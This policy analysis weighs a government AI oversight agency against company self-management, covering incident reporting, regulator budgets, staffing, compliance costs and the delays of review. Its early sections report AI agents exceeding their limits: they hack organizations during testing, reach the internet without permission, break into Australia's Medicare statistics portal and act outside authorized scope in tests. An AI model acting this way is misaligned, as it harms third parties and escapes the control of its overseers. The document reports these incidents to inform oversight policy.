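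An agency could have helped most here by telling other companies what one had learned. Anthropic found the incidents within about a day of starting its search, so it could have found them much earlier if it had known to look. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission. If a regulator had received a report of this and warned other companies, Anthropic might have searched its records eight weeks sooner. The warning would have come too late for the April incident, but it could have prevented any that happened after May.

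Anthropic found three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). If each incident took up a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. To find such rare incidents, an agency would have to make companies search all their records or search them itself with automated tools.

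Outside testers can also have accidents. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, which gave the model internet access by design. Government testing of dangerous abilities creates another place where a model can cause harm, and that risk is one of the costs of an agency.

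### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company learned of the break-in only in August, while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

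OpenAI then took about four weeks to tell the government. On September 10, it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15, so the victim verified part of OpenAI's account. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after the email.

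At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He agreed that the break-in might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Under a rule requiring reports within three days, the government would have known about the hack by mid-August and could have repaired the portal almost four weeks sooner. A staffed reporting line could also have shortened the nine days that the news took to reach senior officials. But neither measure would have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the hack, and an existing cybersecurity office could receive such reports without a new agency. The benefit in this case would also have been small, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described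 the hack as minor.

The Australian government still decided it needed a regulator. On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised an AI safety regulator with powers to evaluate models and penalize companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The law, which the government plans to introduce in 2027, would also make breach reporting compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome that requirement. For now, both companies decide for themselves whether to notify a victim.

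Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Without such protection, a company would have a reason not to search its old records, because each incident it found could lead to a fine.

### Pauses, delays and published reports

The same months also provide evidence for self-management. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). Both companies made these decisions themselves. The pauses followed failures that were already public, so they are better evidence of how companies respond to failures than of how well they prevent them.

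OpenAI's decision in September to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and OpenAI gave up the release because of it. Public pressure may have contributed to the decision. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* notes that OpenAI postponed the launch only days after the Australian break-ins became public.

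These responses were expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of old data for similar incidents. Two days of that search cost as much as California's maximum fine for a violation. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. An agency would have struggled to force companies to act on this scale so quickly, and the companies' own staff would still have had to do much of the work.

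OpenAI also changed its rules so that staff should now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When the company discovered another break-in, at the New South Wales government, it raised the alarm within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. In the Medicare case, almost twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email. But OpenAI still decides when its safeguards are good enough for training to resume, and an agency could check the repairs first.

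Companies have also published facts that embarrass them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats with contractors. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most journalists wrote about another part of the report. An agency would have staff to read such disclosures, ask why the gap had lasted eleven months and check that the company had closed it. They could also request missing information. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, omitted the exact instructions that researchers had given the agents.

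Companies have accepted more outside scrutiny since then, including evaluators inside OpenAI and a voluntary accord with the White House. In early December, Congress still had not agreed on what a binding law should contain, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Unreported incidents and prevented harm

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who favor licensed private verifiers, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is too strong for the Hugging Face case, since Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, but it fits the Anthropic and Medicare cases much better.

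Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain hidden. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations, but its search goes back only to November 2025. The number of disclosures is also a poor guide to which companies are careful. Anthropic told the Australian parliament that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government websites and found none. A company that never searched could also say it had found none, and could look safer than one that searched hard and reported everything.

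Harm that companies prevented is just as difficult to count, because a blocked attack leaves no victim. OpenAI came closest to measuring it after the Hugging Face attack, when it tested how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. If ordinary use showed the same pattern, existing safeguards would prevent most harm of this kind in released products, and an agency could reduce only the remainder. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on a single exercise. An agency could repeat it at every company, including those that have reported no incidents.

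## What an oversight agency costs to set up and run

An agency that tests models at every AI company needs staff, computers and a legal right of entry. Older American regulators, which taxpayers and the regulated industries have funded for decades, give a first idea of what this would cost.

### What existing regulators spend

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. The aviation safety arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and oversees airlines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, who fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal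 agency, supervises the PCAOB and FINRA. The figures below are rounded and come from budgets for 2023 to 2025.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Whom it oversees | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | $944 million | About 2,800 | 94 power reactors, plus other users of nuclear material | Mostly fees on license holders |
| FAA aviation safety | About $1.7 billion | Over 7,000 | Airlines, aircraft makers, repair shops, pilots | Mostly taxes on air travel |
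| FDA human drugs | Over $2 billion | Over 5,000 | Drug makers | About two thirds industry fees |
| PCAOB | About $400 million | About 900 | About 1,500 audit firms | Fees on listed companies and brokers |
| FINRA | Well over $1 billion | About 4,000 | About 3,200 brokerages | Its members |

Oversight budgets average about $270,000 a year for each audit firm and more than $300,000 for each brokerage. The NRC's budget averages about $10 million a year per reactor, which somewhat overstates the cost of overseeing reactors because the agency also oversees hospitals, laboratories and other license holders. An average would mean little for the FAA and the FDA because they oversee so many kinds of companies and people.

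*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a bill House members drafted in June 2026 would have covered firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. By the same calculation, if those five were the only firms covered, an agency with a budget of $100 million a year would cost $20 million per company, about 75 times the PCAOB's figure. But the PCAOB's average includes many tiny audit firms, while the draft bill covered only AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $20 million would be at most 4 percent of revenue for the smallest of them, and 0.1 percent for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

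The ratio is also a poor basis for estimating the cost, because an agency has to build a secure laboratory and develop its tests however many companies it oversees. After that, its workload depends on how many models the companies release and how often they change them.

Cost per employee is a better guide to what an agency would cost. The FAA's safety arm spends about $240,000 a year per employee, the NRC about $340,000 and the PCAOB about $440,000, including salaries, offices, travel and all other expenses. At those rates, $100 million a year would pay for a staff of roughly 230 to 410.

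### What the AI bodies have now

The American body closest to this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with the companies. Its current appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published about the June draft. That would pay for about 35 to 60 people at the rates above. CAISI also has no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a commerce secretary could reorganize it without a vote.

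Britain started its AI Security Institute on a larger scale, with an initial £100 million in 2023, and it had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The European Commission announced in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. The AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, but it also promotes research and the use of AI, so only some of its staff check companies. Like CAISI, the British institute has no legal authority over firms, so a cost per overseen firm would be meaningless for both.

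The June draft, written by Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, would have raised CAISI's funding to $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. CAISI would have used the money to test frontier models and license the private verifiers that companies would have had to hire. Another House bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for a similar center, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9363*. That center would write voluntary standards and evaluate advanced systems, and the House Science Committee (2026) text would give the Commerce Department 60 days to set it up. Both sums are authorizations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

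Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills, and the one with the safety rules, the FRONTIER Act, authorizes no money to carry them out. As introduced on July 23, it gives the work to a new office under an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and doesn't mention CAISI. The office would have no special power to hire experts and could charge only narrow fees. It would have 180 days to write its main regulations, and it would also have to license verifiers and review incident reports. With so little money, the office could approve verifiers' applications and file companies' reports, but it would struggle to check whether the verifiers or the reports were any good.

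Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would let stricter state laws survive alongside the federal one. She still hadn't released the text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the text will determine whether the office gets a budget. The rest of the package has also moved slowly. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

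### How many people the job takes

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to estimate the size of an AI agency. It compares nine systems of outside checking, eight American and one European, including aircraft certification, medical software approval, audits of company accounts and nuclear plant cybersecurity. It scores each industry on "criticality", which combines the harm outsiders could suffer, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved.

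Government staff did more of the checking in industries where failures could do serious harm and a few firms dominated the market. FAA staff help write the rules for aircraft, gather evidence and judge it. Private laboratories test radio devices, which are numerous and rarely dangerous, and the government checks the laboratories.

To estimate what AI would need, Stein and colleagues counted the government staff who do the checking in each industry, divided by the industry's revenue and multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. They did this for seven of the nine cases:

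| Industry | Government staff on checking | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

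They conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of people if advanced AI proves as critical as aviation or nuclear power. They call the estimates rough, and the details support that description. The FAA figure depends on assuming that staff divide their time evenly among the duties the agency lists. The nuclear figure is based on 36 people and a market of about half a billion dollars, so a small error in either number would change the result by hundreds of jobs.

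Scaling staff by revenue is also questionable, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI industry's revenue reached $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply an agency of about 2,900 people. But if the same five companies released the same number of models, the agency's work would hardly change.

The row for company accounts understates the cost. It is based on only the two SEC staff who handle the PCAOB's appointments and budget, and omits the PCAOB's own 900 employees because the PCAOB is legally a private body. A government that licenses private verifiers can likewise keep its own payroll very small, but the AI companies still have to pay for the verifiers' staff.

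A second estimate by Stein and colleagues avoids revenue altogether. They list the tasks in a full audit of one model and estimate the staff each would take within one to three years if the risks prove serious. Paperwork and standard tests are cheap. Automated benchmarks, for example, would take one to three people for a week. Four kinds of hands-on work would each take 10 to 100 people for a month:

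- outside experts, such as biologists, probing the model for dangerous knowledge
- engineers using extra software and access to the model's internals to draw out hidden abilities, such as deceiving its testers
- studies of how people behave when they use the model
- studies of the model's effects on society

Together, these four would take 40 to 400 person-months for each model. If five companies each released four major models or updates a year, the agency would need about 70 to 670 people for this work alone. At the older regulators' costs per employee, that would cost between $17 million and $300 million a year. The range is wide partly because the low end adds up all the low guesses and the high end adds up all the high ones. CAISI's present budget is just below this range, and the $100 million in the June draft is well within it.

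The agency would need far fewer people if others collected the evidence. Stein and colleagues estimate that judging a model's test results takes 3 to 20 people a month, so the same 20 releases a year would need 5 to 33 people working year-round. But the agency would then depend on evidence from the companies or from auditors they pay.

Stein and colleagues recommend that government staff, or experts the government appoints, run the tests that need access to a model's internals or involve national security. Private auditors under government supervision would check companies' management and most of their security, and run standard benchmarks.

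### Adding a check compared with taking over the work

The FAA relies on a form of self-management, delegating much of the work of certifying aircraft to employees of the manufacturers. Critics attacked this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. In March 2019, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

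The FAA's whole aviation safety budget that year was about $1.3 billion, so ending delegation would have more than doubled it. The 10,000 new employees would also have been more than five times the roughly 1,800 people Stein and colleagues count as doing the FAA's checking. Elwell was defending delegation when he gave his estimate, so he had reason to overstate the cost. But even if the true cost was half his estimate, replacing the manufacturers' staff would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year more than supervising them.

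The gap is probably at least as large for AI. The search of old records that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack costs more than $500,000 a day, so $100 million would pay for less than 200 days of it. An agency with that budget couldn't do the search for OpenAI, let alone for five companies. It could require each company to search, set a standard for thoroughness, and check a sample of the results. When an agency adds to self-management in this way, the companies pay for much of the safety work it requires, which keeps its own budget low.

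### Pay

Inspectors who can examine a frontier model are scarce. Stein and colleagues found average American salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep learning engineers in 2024, compared with about $122,000 for a cybersecurity analyst at a nuclear plant. The leading AI companies pay their senior researchers much more than these market-wide averages. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, is capped a little below $200,000.

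The June draft would have let CAISI pay critical technical experts above that scale. Paying 100 experts $500,000 each would use half of a $100 million budget. An agency that paid less would have to recruit people who care more about the work than the money, as the British institute has done, or accept less experienced staff.

A regulator could save money by hiring lawyers and waiting for violations to surface, instead of hiring monitors to inspect and examine, but it would then be a different kind of agency. Stein and colleagues reproduce a 2019 count by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo of lawyers and monitors at federal regulators. Monitors make up more than 85 percent of the two groups combined at the FAA, the FDA and the NRC, but 3 percent at the Federal Trade Commission, which mainly investigates and sues. In aviation and medical devices, 70 to 90 percent of the staff who do the checking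 are technical specialists.

### Computing power

An agency that tests models often has to run them many times. The Anthropic incidents in the previous section occurred three times in about 141,000 test runs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing behavior that rare at least once, a tester would need about the same number of runs. If each run of an AI agent cost $10, one kind of test on one model would cost $1.4 million, and the agency would have to pay that again after each major update.

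Companies could supply the computing power, since they already own the machines and the models. That would remove most of the expense from the public budget, but the agency would have to confirm that the model on the company's machines was the one the company planned to release. It would also need some computers of its own for work it didn't want the company to see.

### Secure access

Tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks produce results that criminals would want. A company could also spoil a test by accidentally training its model on the questions, since the model may then score well without being safe. An agency therefore needs secure rooms and networks, and staff with security clearances for the most sensitive work.

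The government already has some of what an oversight agency would need. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defense, and secure computing. The government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods, and people with the companies' skills. Khan adds that agencies have no workable arrangements for sharing classified material with model testers, and thinks this may prove harder to solve than gathering the intelligence. The problem wouldn't be a large item in any budget, but it could delay even a well-funded agency.

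### Speed of hiring

OpenAI's proposal would require companies to submit a model to CAISI before release, but CAISI couldn't block the release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. If a full test takes 100 person-months, toward the lower end of the range above, an agency with 100 testers could finish 12 models a year. If companies released 20, the agency would spend its whole budget and eight models would still go out without a completed review.

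Money alone wouldn't close that gap quickly. Khan expects developing the methods, definitions and pool of qualified assessors to take several years, and warns Congress against canceling state laws before the federal system can function. An agency's costs would therefore start well before its benefits. In the first year or two it would pay for recruitment, clearances and test development while the companies went on checking themselves much as they do now.

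The number of releases also varies from month to month, and a government agency can't adjust its staff numbers that quickly. Stein and colleagues suggest that an agency keep some spare capacity, or sign contracts in advance with accredited experts at universities and private firms to call in at busy times. Spare staff cost money in quiet months, but they could develop tests then. Outside experts cost less when idle, but many will have worked for the companies or hope to.

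Khan argues that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government staff could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. Having so few companies keeps the agency's workload manageable but complicates its funding. Stein and colleagues favor a mixture of public money and industry fees. If fees covered the whole budget and five companies split them equally, each would provide a fifth of the agency's income, and if one dropped out, the agency would have to cut staff or raise the others' fees. The PCAOB spreads its fees across thousands of listed companies and brokers, so it can offend any one of them without putting much of its income at risk.

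## What oversight costs the companies and the public

An agency's budget pays for its own staff and computers, but companies also spend money answering its questions, customers may wait longer for new models, and everyone can lose if a reviewer leaks a secret or makes the wrong decision. No agency has inspected frontier models for long enough to measure these costs, so the evidence comes from official forecasts for narrower AI rules, and from financial audits and drug approval, where economists have studied similar costs for decades.

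### Staff time and fees

A review starts costing a company money before the reviewer arrives. According to Homewood and colleagues, senior managers have to negotiate its terms, and the review takes longer when the evidence is scattered across several teams. Some of this work is the same whether the review is broad or narrow. They suggest appointing one employee as the reviewer's contact and involving lawyers early.

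Governments have estimated the cost of two sets of rules that require much less. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares the official figures with estimates from three chatbots. Rinehart wrote it for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation.

California's figures cover changes to its consumer privacy law. Economists working for the state asked people in industry how long a required risk assessment would take and estimated 120 hours in the first year. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per business. Giving consumers a way to opt out of automated decisions would take programmers 240 to 360 hours and cost about $22,000 to $33,000. Cybersecurity audits, the part of the package closest to an outside review, made up $2 billion of a first-year total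 of about $3.4 billion.

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies with the largest models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The rule never took effect. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each.

Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate the same work. The table gives hours per company in the first year:

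| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal quarterly reports | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The table gives weak support for that, since ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule was below the official figure and the chatbots' estimates differed by a factor of four. None of the chatbots had access to a company's accounts. A 2018 review that he cites gives a better reason to doubt official estimates. In it, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours, so the errors ran in both directions.

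His ten-year totals are less reliable. He uses the state's own numbers to put the California risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But the state expected them to cost $207 million in the first year and no more than $62 million in each later year, or at most about $765 million over ten years. His totals for automated decisions are too high by a similar factor of about nine.

Reports of this kind would cost a frontier company very little. Even Claude's 1,140 hours, at the $100.61 an hour that California assumed for lawyers, would cost about $115,000. Trade groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate was far too low, and one technology executive guessed that the reports would cost a company up to $815,500 a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

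Hands-on testing would cost far more. Based on staffing estimates by Stein and colleagues, testing four models a year would cost roughly $3 million to $60 million per company, whether the agency does the work or the company hires a licensed verifier. The company's own engineers would also have to help. If they spent one hour for every four that the testers worked, each company would need the equivalent of about 3 to 33 full-time staff, who would cost up to $17 million a year at $500,000 each. Together, these costs would be at most 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but could reach 15 percent for one that takes in $500 million.

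### Why small companies pay more

American listed companies have had to combine self-management with an outside check since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess their own company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. An outside auditor must then report on those controls. The cost of the auditor's report is a fair guide to what an AI agency's reviews might add to companies' costs.

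In 2006, GAO found that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, Fox News reported at the time. That was almost nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth more than $1 billion. These were total audit fees, and section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act accounted for only part of them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation reported at the same time that the higher costs had led more small companies to leave the stock market.

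The gap also reflects differences in internal controls. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* quotes a GAO explanation that large companies can afford better controls, so their auditors have less to test. A small AI company with patchy records of its training runs and safety tests would take longer to inspect than a large one that logs everything.

The SEC (2009) surveyed financial executives in late 2008 and early 2009 and found that companies spent most of their compliance money on their own staff and other in-house work, and less on the outside auditor's fee. After regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007, the average cost for companies that needed the outside report fell from $2.9 million to $2.3 million. Part of the early expense therefore came from a badly designed rule and from companies doing the work for the first time.

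GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) more recently compared costs in a sample of 96 companies and found them 19 percent higher at those that needed the auditor's report than at those that didn't. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies, and the two groups differed in size, so 19 percent is only a rough measure of what the outside check added.

To spare small companies the burden, regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. But GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than the others.

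An exemption for small AI companies could be dangerous, because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Under Anthropic's proposed thresholds, a startup that spent $800 million a year on research and had no sales would be exempt. A threshold based only on training compute would cover it, but the startup would face the same fixed costs as its richer rivals. Lawmakers could cover every developer of a frontier model and charge fees in proportion to revenue. That would spread the reviewers' costs, but not the work required of each company's staff.

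### Leaks

A reviewer who has seen a company's security systems knows where they are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies, or about a dozen a year among thousands of companies. That rate is low, but it includes only incidents that came to light. The loss could also be much larger for an AI company, since a thief with a model's weights could run the model without any of its safeguards.

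Homewood and colleagues' main example is the theft of customer data from Capital One, an American bank. They describe the thief as an insider at Amazon Web Services who found the weakness during a compliance review. According to American prosecutors, however, she had left Amazon years earlier and found the bank's badly configured system with a scanning tool she had built. The case is a good reason to worry about misconfigured systems, but it doesn't show a reviewer abusing access.

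Banks and cloud companies already manage the risk that reviewers will leak sensitive information. They let reviewers read the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room, record which files each person opens and divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Reviewers can also work on the company's premises, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, so that model weights never leave the building. These precautions slow the review. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI already accept outside checks on their security.

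### Delay

Most of what economists know about the cost of delay comes from American drug regulation. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended the system that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time.

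Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much patients lost from the 1962 change in drug rules. He used earlier data to work out how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then predicted that about 40 a year would have appeared under the old rules. Drug makers introduced only about 16. Patients wasted less money on drugs that didn't work, but Peltzman found this gain much smaller than the loss from missing good drugs. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

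His prediction assumes that the old pattern would have continued, and there is reason to doubt that. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison because its rules were looser in those years. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain. They attributed the difference to regulation and concluded that the 1962 law had probably at least doubled the cost of developing a new drug. That is a large effect, but smaller than the American decline alone would suggest.

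In 1992, Congress tried to speed up drug approval without lowering the standard. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug makers pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency agrees to deadlines. It aimed to review most urgent drugs within six months and most others within twelve. Approval times fell sharply. In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) attributed the drop to the larger staff and found that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for those reviewers.

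Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, valued the faster access at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that, on extreme assumptions, drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons could have caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. The calculation leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

Studies of drug safety after 1992 have reached different conclusions. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) found no significant change in the share of drugs that left the market for safety reasons. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) also counted new "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. After up to 16 years on sale, about 27 of every 100 drugs approved under the new system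 had received such a warning or left the market, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it. Better detection of side effects could explain some of the increase.

The FDA's review deadlines may have caused some harm. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadline and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this result. If the finding is right, an AI agency with a deadline and too few testers would have the same problem. OpenAI's proposal to let a company release its model when the reviewers run out of time avoids rushed approvals only by allowing releases before the review is finished.

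The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. Much of the delay in medicine comes from trials on patients, which take years, while tests of a model take weeks. A patient may also have no substitute for a delayed drug, whereas a company waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. But a few weeks matter more in AI, because a model may be out of date within a year. If a month's review delays a model that would have been the best available for six months, its users lose a sixth of that period.

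### The $600 billion estimate

The largest cost figure in the American debate also depends on delay. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculates how much the federal government would save by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws, a step known as preemption. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

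The estimate has two parts:

- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** Wagener takes a CCIA finding that AI tools make workers 15 percent more productive and assumes that uniform rules would raise the use of AI by 20 percent. The result is a 3 percent gain on the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over ten years.
- **More tax revenue, $561 billion.** He takes a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and applies the government's usual 17.3 percent share.

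In the second part, Wagener credits preemption with the entire forecast effect, but as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, the forecast covers the effect of generative AI as a whole. His calculation implies that AI would add nothing to the American economy by 2035 if state laws remained in force. In the first part, though, he has preemption raising the use of AI by only a fifth. Applying the same fifth to the tax revenue would cut the total from $600 billion to about $150 billion, and he offers no evidence for the fifth either.

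Wagener's estimate depends heavily on its inputs, as an earlier version shows. In May 2025, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* put the savings at up to $269 billion. Six months later, Wagener had lowered his estimate of contract savings from $65 billion to $39 billion and raised his estimate of tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because he had switched to a different growth forecast.

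Neither version measures the cost of an oversight agency. Wagener worries that companies would have to follow up to 50 different sets of rules, so a single federal agency whose rules replaced state laws would still produce the savings he estimates. The 131 state laws he counts cover all kinds of AI, while the agency proposals cover a handful of frontier developers. He also leaves out any harm the state laws prevent.

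### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Suppose companies develop 200 models, of which 190 are harmless and 10 would each cause $2 billion of damage. An agency's tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models that reach it but wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. Each wrongly flagged model costs its users and developer $200 million before the agency corrects the mistake.

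The agency would flag 19 harmless models, at a cost of $3.8 billion. What it saves depends on how many dangerous models the companies would have released without it:

| Dangerous models the companies miss | Harm the agency prevents | Cost of mistaken refusals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8 billion | $3.8 billion | Gain of $4.2 billion |
| 3 | $4.8 billion | $3.8 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
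| 1 | $1.6 billion | $3.8 billion | Loss of $2.2 billion |

With the same tests, the agency is worthwhile if the companies miss three dangerous models but not if they miss only one. Stricter tests can make the agency cost more than it saves, even when the companies miss five. If it caught 95 percent of the dangerous models but flagged 30 percent of the harmless ones, it would prevent $9.5 billion of harm, while its mistaken refusals would cost $11.4 billion.

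The calculation may overstate the agency's benefit. A model that fooled the company's tests may also fool the agency's, especially if both use the same methods, so the agency may catch far fewer than 80 percent of what companies miss. The calculation could also understate the benefit, since a single catastrophe could cost far more than $2 billion.

Officials also have a reason to prefer wrongly refusing a model to wrongly approving one. People will know who approved a model that later causes a disaster, but few will notice a mistaken refusal. An agency left to itself would therefore tend to be too strict, while companies have incentives to be too lenient.

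### The export controls of June 2026

The United States has already had a costly dispute over whether the government should have withdrawn a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

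On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter barring foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. The letter gave no details of the danger, and officials described their evidence only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

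The department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had tested the reported technique on older and weaker models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the same attack code. If so, the order kept a model from the public for more than two weeks because of an ability that anyone could already get elsewhere. The government hasn't published its own evidence.

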